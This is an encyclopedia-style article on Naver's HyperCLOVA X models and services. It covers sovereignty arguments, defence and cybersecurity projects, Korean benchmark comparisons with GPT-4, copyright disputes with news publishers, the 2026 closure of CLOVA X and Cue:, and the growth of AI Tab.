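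A company may decide that better answers are worth some loss of control. An official at a Korean AI start-up told The Asia Business Daily in 2024 that "there are many models that can replace HyperCLOVA X" and that it was hard to find anything it did better than its competitors. Cho Sung-bae, a computer scientist at Yonsei University, thought Naver was hesitating because constant updates cost so much. Since April 2025, CLOVA Studio has also accepted requests in the format of OpenAI's API, which makes it easier for OpenAI's customers to try Naver's model and for Naver's customers to leave.

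Naver Cloud's main reply is that a foreign supplier might cut customers off. On 24 June 2026, after a suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Naver Cloud executive Kang Min-seok warned that a foreign company or government could restrict access to a model at any time. He said defence and public services, which need a stable supply for years, should depend on foreign models as little as possible. Nam (2026), in *페이블5가 촉발한 외산 AI 리스크*, reports that Naver Cloud was planning a government-only section of its Sejong data centre, with separate power and no physical connection to the internet.

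The risk is real, and a contract with a foreign provider can't remove it, but it comes from using a model on someone else's servers. A foreign company can't easily switch off a model that a customer has downloaded and runs in Korea. Naver Cloud accepts this in practice, since at the same event it described a platform that would offer foreign downloadable models alongside its own. It also works with the French developer Mistral to bring AI to Korean factories without sending their data abroad, according to Mistral's *NAVER Cloud*.

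By October 2026 Naver Cloud had changed its definition of sovereignty to match. Bae Sung-jun, another executive, described sovereign AI as the ability to build, run and change the whole system by decisions made in Korea, even with foreign chips and models. *컴퓨팅 주권은 소유 아닌 의사결정권* (Choi Hyo-kyung, 2026) quotes him as saying that practically no country can supply every layer itself. This definition is more realistic than the earlier "fully own", but it weakens the case for HyperCLOVA X in particular, because a customer could meet it by running another company's model on Naver's cloud.

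Bae also conceded that private companies tend to prefer global cloud providers, partly for compatibility with their operations abroad. Foreign companies had 62.1% of Korea's market for rented computing infrastructure in 2021. He saw the public sector as practically the only stable source of demand for Korean providers and asked the government to buy more from them, which could benefit Naver Cloud.

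Nam reports that by June 2026 about 40 ministries and public bodies were building AI services in the test environment of a shared government platform. The interior ministry helped pay for these experiments, but each organization will have to fund a finished service from its own budget, so the number that continue will be a better measure of demand than the initial 40.

### Defence, security and manufacturing in 2026

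Naver still listed CLOVA Studio and Neurocloud as its key HyperCLOVA X services in August 2026, but Naver Cloud was increasingly developing models for particular industries. Lee Na-yeon's *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?* (2026) describes this as a move away from competing on general performance alone.

The sovereignty argument is strongest in defence, since an army can hardly send secrets to a foreign API. Naver Cloud set up a defence task force in June 2026 and released HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a small model that processes text, images, video and sound on drones and tactical vehicles. For larger systems, it proposes to partly train a model on public and unclassified data. Engineers would then move it to the military network and finish training it on classified data, as Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported in *왜 네이버가 국방에?*. They would start with logistics, training and administration, where results are easier to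 measure.

These are mostly plans. Naver Cloud's head of defence business called the company a newcomer to the field. Its agreement with the Army Logistics Command, which Edaily's *軍 조달·정비·물류도 AI로* (2026) covered in November, is a memorandum, not an order.

Naver Cloud has won a government project to develop AI models for cybersecurity. It leads a consortium of 33 organisations that is building models of about 700 billion parameters, Kim (2026) reports in *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정*. HyperCLOVA X will specialise in defending systems and EXAONE, a model from Naver's Korean rival LG, in attacking them, so that work on each can inform the other. Naver Cloud is using 4,000 of its own Nvidia B200 chips, compared with 256 from the government. The consortium will test the models in seven sectors, including power and finance, and plans to publish them for commercial use.

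The manufacturing work is less advanced. In March 2026 Naver Cloud agreed to develop models for factories and defence with the Korean company Konan Technology. Naver Cloud also relies partly on training methods and data from the American company Nvidia's Nemotron models to develop HyperCLOVA X for Korean industry, according to Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"*.

In Naver Cloud's largest recent deal, an American AI company agreed to buy about 2 trillion won of computing services, according to Han. That is roughly ten times the enterprise division's third-quarter revenue. Naver expects to start booking revenue from this business in the first half of 2027.

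## Reception in Korea, tests against rivals and the 2026 closure

### Launch day and the share price

Naver presented its new products at DAN 23 with prepared images and videos, whereas Google and OpenAI had demonstrated their chatbots in real time, according to Daum's *Naver pins AI hopes on Korea-specific services*, a Korea JoongAng Daily story. In one of them, CLOVA X answered a request for a rental car suitable for driving with children on Jeju Island by listing three cars, with buttons for reserving them through Socar. That Skill was not available to the public until November.

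When CLOVA X opened that afternoon, so many people used it at once that replies were slow or failed. Daum's *Naver market cap plunges due to AI stumbles, interest rate hike* (2023) reports that Naver's shares rose 6.2% on 24 August and fell 7.8% the next day. This left them about 2% below their price before the launch. The Korean stock exchange closes at 3:30 p.m. and CLOVA X opened at 4 p.m., so investors bought before anyone could try the chatbot and sold after people had tried it.

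Lee Seung-hoon, an analyst at IBK Securities, thought the access problems had raised doubts about the model's performance. Lee Ji-eun of Daishin Securities objected that Naver had not shown how the model would make money.

The same article gives a much larger loss of 3.7 trillion won in market value over a month and attributes part of it to disappointment with Naver's AI. But that month began on 7 August, well before the launch, and rising interest rates were hurting technology shares in general. The fall on 25 August is better evidence of how investors reacted to the product.

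### First impressions of the chatbot

In the week after the launch, Baek reported in *Users split over Naver's new generative AI service* that testers who got past the waiting list found CLOVA X more accurate than ChatGPT or Bard on Korean subjects such as restaurants and places to visit. They also found it rigid when they asked for something creative. When asked about a rebellion of wizards in the medieval kingdom of Goryeo, CLOVA X replied that no such records existed, while ChatGPT made up a plausible story.

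Asia Business Daily's *Detailed Information on Korea, More Than ChatGPT* reached a similar verdict. CLOVA X attached news articles to its answers, so readers could check them, and it correctly named Yoon Suk-yeol as president. The free ChatGPT declined to answer because its information stopped in 2021. That was an advantage for CLOVA X users in 2023, but it came from newer information and would have disappeared once OpenAI supplied the same. ChatGPT wrote more fluently. On Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, it set out several points of view, while CLOVA X only summarised events.

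### Korean benchmarks

Exams allow a firmer comparison than users' impressions do. In *KMMLU*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 35,030 multiple-choice questions in 45 subjects from Korean licence exams, a civil-service test and the university entrance exam. Many earlier Korean tests were translations of American ones, with questions that assumed knowledge of American law or slang.

HyperCLOVA X answered 53.40% of the questions correctly, compared with 59.95% for GPT-4, 50.18% for Google's Gemini Pro and 42.47% for GPT-3.5. Guessing would score 25%, and most of the licence exams require 80% to pass, although the researchers had kept the questions that human candidates found hardest. Four of the nine authors worked at Naver Cloud, so the benchmark was not fully independent, but GPT-4 still outscored their employer's model.

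In February 2024 Naver Cloud announced that HyperCLOVA X had beaten GPT-4 on the Korea-specific questions in the KMMLU benchmark, which make up about a fifth of the test, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Surpasses ChatGPT in Korean Performance Evaluation*. In Korean history it led by 44% to 35%. But on a later version of *KMMLU* with 1,305 hand-picked Korea-specific questions (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 scored 51.21% and HyperCLOVA X 50.00%. The two models were practically tied, with a difference of about 16 questions.

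Naver's Korean training did help. HyperCLOVA X scored 3.4 points lower on the Korea-specific set than on the whole exam, while GPT-4 scored 8.7 points lower. But GPT-4 was strong enough in general to make up for its larger drop. Both models missed all 31 questions in one group about the Security Services Industry Act, a frequently amended Korean law, which is a reason for caution about using either for legal work.

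The scores also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. On a harder set of 4,104 questions, they had the models write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. HyperCLOVA X's score rose from 17.06% to 27.11%, while a newer version of GPT-4 fell from 30.52% to 25.28%, with its largest drop in the humanities and social sciences. The researchers suspected that models without enough Korean training produced faulty explanations for questions that depended on Korean context.

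Naver Cloud published its own tests in April 2024 in *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report*. The larger of its two HyperCLOVA X models averaged 72.07 on three Korean benchmarks, compared with 48.92 for LLaMA 2 70b, Meta's largest model in that series. LLaMA 2 was easy to beat in Korean, and about 98% of its replies in a Korean chat test were in English. EEVE, a much smaller model adapted to Korean from a foreign one, averaged 60.10, about halfway between the two.

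The two large models scored almost the same in English, with 58.25 for HyperCLOVA X and 58.33 for LLaMA 2. But HyperCLOVA X did badly on English-language trivia. It scored 24.07 on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, where LLaMA 2 scored 37.09, and 63.58 on TriviaQA, where LLaMA 2 scored 75.62. Naver Cloud attributed this to a lack of knowledge of Western culture.

The main results leave out GPT-4. A separate comparison includes it on two of the three Korean benchmarks, where HyperCLOVA X scores 81.41 and GPT-4 scores 71.99. Naver Cloud said that constraints on the rivals' APIs prevented it from running every test. But the Korean benchmark it left out was KMMLU, and Son and colleagues had already published a GPT-4 score on KMMLU that was higher than HyperCLOVA X's. Adding that score would cut HyperCLOVA X's lead from 9.4 points to about 4, although the two tests used different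 versions of GPT-4.

The remaining lead comes almost entirely from one benchmark, HAE-RAE Bench, and largely from its vocabulary questions. HyperCLOVA X scored 82.25 on loan words to GPT-4's 38.46, and 93.09 on rare words to GPT-4's 63.70. It also scored higher on history. The two models scored about the same on reading comprehension, at 81.43 and 81.21. They also scored about the same on KoBigBench, which Naver wrote.

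The only test here of the public chatbot, CLOVA X, comes from medicine. *Performance of ChatGPT in the In-Training Examination for Anesthesiology and Pain Medicine* (Yoon, Oh and colleagues, 2024) tested three chatbots on 398 questions from Korean exams for trainee anaesthetists. CLOVA X got 37.2% right and the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, got 37.7%. GPT-4 scored 67.8% on the Korean questions and 75.4% when the researchers translated them into English. The cutoffs for trainees are between 50 and 60, but their exams also include questions with images.

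| Test | Naver | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| KMMLU, all subjects | 53.40 | 59.95 |
| KMMLU, Korea-specific questions | 50.00 | 51.21 |
| KMMLU, Korean history | 44 | 35 |
| HAE-RAE Bench, Korean language and culture | 84.14 | 65.60 |
| KoBigBench, Naver's general Korean test | 78.68 | 78.38 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, English reasoning | 53.51 | 64.26 |
| AGIEval, English exams | 53.25 | 60.00 |
| Korean anaesthesiology exams (CLOVA X) | 37.2 | 67.8 |

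The benchmark scores are for the larger HyperCLOVA X model in early 2024, not the model Naver launched in August 2023, and they don't show how good Naver's or OpenAI's current models are. The scores support a narrow version of Naver's claim for that period. HyperCLOVA X was better than GPT-4 at questions about Korean words and Korean history, but GPT-4 was better at hard questions asked in Korean on most other subjects.

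### Cue: against Bard and ChatGPT

Cue: could look things up, so users had more reason to care about its accuracy than its exam results. In September 2023 a reporter for The Asia Business Daily put the same questions to Cue: and its rivals. The reporter first asked for a weekend brunch restaurant in Mullae-dong, a Seoul neighbourhood, preferably with a terrace and without a ban on children. Cue: found three and added that one had widely spaced tables. Some of Bard's suggestions were in Icheon, a city outside Seoul, and ChatGPT recommended restaurants that did not exist.

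Naver had designed Cue: for this type of question, and blog reviews gave it details that an ordinary map listing might lack. It did worse on news. Asked when Japan had begun to discharge the Fukushima water, Bard answered 1:03 p.m. on 24 August, while Cue: replied that Japan was still adjusting plans to start around August. One of the articles Cue: listed as a source had newer information, so the search had worked and the error came when Cue: selected or summarised the evidence.

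The reporter also tried a sentence in Busan dialect that asks whether someone has eaten at a certain Dunkin' Donuts. Bard's answer involved eating a dog. Cue: recognised the dialect and explained the question, and the newspaper marked its answer as accurate. However, Cue: put the shop near Haeundae, while in the English version of the article the sentence names "Gang-an-ri", presumably Gwangalli, a different beach in the same city. Unless the translation is at fault, Cue: got the location wrong.

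In one reporter's test, Cue: did better than Bard at finding a restaurant and worse at reporting an event from the previous month. The reporter asked only a handful of questions, too few to give an error rate for any of the three products.

### The dispute over news articles

Naver promoted its Korean archive as an advantage over foreign companies, but news publishers questioned its right to use their content in it. On 24 April 2025, the Korean newspaper association filed a complaint with the Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition regulator. The association accused Naver of training HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X on news without permission and asked for transparency and fair compensation, according to OECD's *Naver Faces Investigation for Unauthorized AI News Data Usage*. The complaint also covered Naver's AI search answers, which the association said could distort or omit the sources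 of the news they used.

Naver replied that it did not use news without consent. The OECD page's title refers to an investigation, but the press reports on the page describe only a complaint, which does not establish whether Naver broke the law.

The three main broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, sued Naver in Seoul for copyright infringement, alleging that it had trained AI on their news without authorization. Naver answered that its existing content agreements allowed the training, according to the OECD's *Korean Broadcasters Sue Naver Over Alleged Unauthorized AI Training on News Content* (2025). The dispute is largely about what the broadcasters agreed to. At a hearing in August 2026, Naver told the court that it had informed them in 2018 and 2020 of its plans to develop AI with their news. In *Naver's pre-ChatGPT AI disclosures disputed in South Korean copyright trial*, Yoo (2026) reports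 the broadcasters' reply that generative AI in its present form appeared only years after they had signed.

Both positions are reasonable. Naver can point to a notice that mentioned AI. But in 2018 a broadcaster probably expected AI to sort or recommend articles, since Naver's first large language model was still three years away. A program that answers questions about the news can take readers from the companies that reported it, and a broadcaster that had foreseen this might have asked for more money or refused.

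Lee Sang-jin (2026) reports in *지상파 3사·네이버 ‘AI 무단학습’ 소송 내년 2월 선고* that the two sides finished their arguments on 1 December 2026 and that the Seoul Central District Court plans to rule in February 2027. The case is the first of its kind in Korea, so other publishers will probably use the ruling in their own negotiations.

Blogs supplied far more of HyperCLOVA's training text than news did. Naver Cloud says on Futurium that it gathered its blog, Cafe and Knowledge iN text with users' consent over more than 20 years. The broadcasters' argument could also apply to this text. Someone who accepted Naver's terms to start a blog in 2005 had no reason to expect that their posts would train a chatbot.

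### How many people used them

On 30 November 2023 Naver added Cue: to its main search engine, so beta testers no longer had to visit a separate page to use it. A long, conversational query could now bring up an answer from Cue: above the ordinary results. Naver's example was a search for a restaurant in Seongsu-dong that had parking and took reservations for Christmas. The feature was available only on computers and only to people already in the beta, and Naver planned to extend it to phones in 2024 (NAVER, 2023).

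The size of Cue:'s audience is unknown because Naver kept its query numbers confidential. On 5 September 2023, KED Global's *Naver raises S.Korean market lead thanks to LLM HyperCLOVA X* credited the model with lifting Naver's share of Korean searches from a low in the mid-50s percent that May. This is hard to believe, because CLOVA X had been open to people from a waiting list for less than two weeks and Cue: had not yet opened.

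The successors reached far more people. Naver used the technology from Cue: to build AI Briefing, which summarizes search results and is open to all Naver Search users. *AI reshapes Korea's search market as Naver surges and Daum plots comeback* (Park, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, Naver aimed to show AI Briefing for about 40% of all queries by the end of the year. AI Tab, a conversational search that accepts follow-up questions and connects to shopping and bookings, began as a beta in late April 2026.

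### The closure and its two explanations

Naver closed CLOVA X and Cue: on 9 April 2026, before AI Tab appeared and about four weeks after Digital Today reported the plan. Naver described the two services as a laboratory for HyperCLOVA X. It said the experiments had succeeded and that it was now moving the results into search and shopping, where everyone could use them.

People in the industry who spoke to Digital Today saw the change less flatteringly, as a retreat from competing as a standalone AI platform on the strength of the model to adding AI to services that already had users and could earn money. One official said Naver and its Korean rival Kakao were past the stage of opening new markets through standalone services.

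The two accounts describe the same actions by Naver but differ on whether it had wanted a different outcome. Naver is right that the work survived, since AI Briefing and AI Tab do much of what it had promised for Cue:. The laboratory description fits CLOVA X less well, because Naver launched it as a competitor to ChatGPT and would have had good reason to keep it if it had been popular. The Korea Times later listed the closures alongside those of Naver's music and video services, as part of a wider effort to drop slow-growing products.

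Kakao's experience supports the industry's reading. The company closed its own AI app, Kanana, in October 2026, about 17 months after the beta began. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition* that about 13 million people had signed up by the end of June for ChatGPT for Kakao, which puts OpenAI's chatbot inside Kakao's messaging app.

### AI Tab and ChatGPT in 2026

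AI Tab passed 3 million monthly users within a month of its beta. Naver launched it fully on 25 June, and Choi Soo-yeon told investors that it had more than 10 million by early August. Lee So-Hyun (2026), in *Naver's AI Tab Surpasses 10 Million Users*, also quotes Choi as saying the share of users who came back each week had more than doubled since early testing. Neither CLOVA X nor Cue: started with such a prominent place in the country's largest search engine, so their obscurity is partly a result of how Naver released them and can't be blamed entirely on the model.

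ChatGPT's mobile app had about 18.76 million monthly users in Korea in October 2026, up 43.8% from a year earlier, according to the tracking service Mobile Index. This figure is not fully comparable with Naver's. Naver counted its users in August, while Mobile Index estimated ChatGPT's two months later and excluded people who use it only in a browser. Naver's count may also include people who tapped AI Tab only once during a search. Even so, ChatGPT had nearly twice Naver's audience without a Korean search engine to bring in users. Anthropic's Claude app had grown about fifteenfold in a year to 2.1 million users.

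Naver has kept most of its share of the search market. Its share averaged 63.82% from January until the AI Tab beta and 66.34% in the following seven weeks. Some headlines gave a figure above 80%, but Financial News' *Naver's search market share tops 80% after AI search boost* (2026) notes that Naver reached that level only briefly. The 2.5-point rise followed the launch of the AI Tab beta, which may have caused it, but comparing two periods can't rule out other causes. The statistics also leave out questions that people take straight to ChatGPT, because they don't count chatbots as search engines.

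Naver's advertising figures bear more directly on Lee Ji-eun's 2023 complaint that the company had no way to make money from its model. In the second quarter of 2026 Naver said that advertisers paid 30% more per click in AI Briefing than in ordinary search, that users were over 30% more likely to click, and that purchases followed more than three times as often. Naver may be choosing to show these ads on queries from people who are already close to buying, which could explain some of the difference. Its total revenue rose 16.2% that quarter to a record 3.39 trillion won, but operating profit fell 0.2% because of heavy spending on AI infrastructure.
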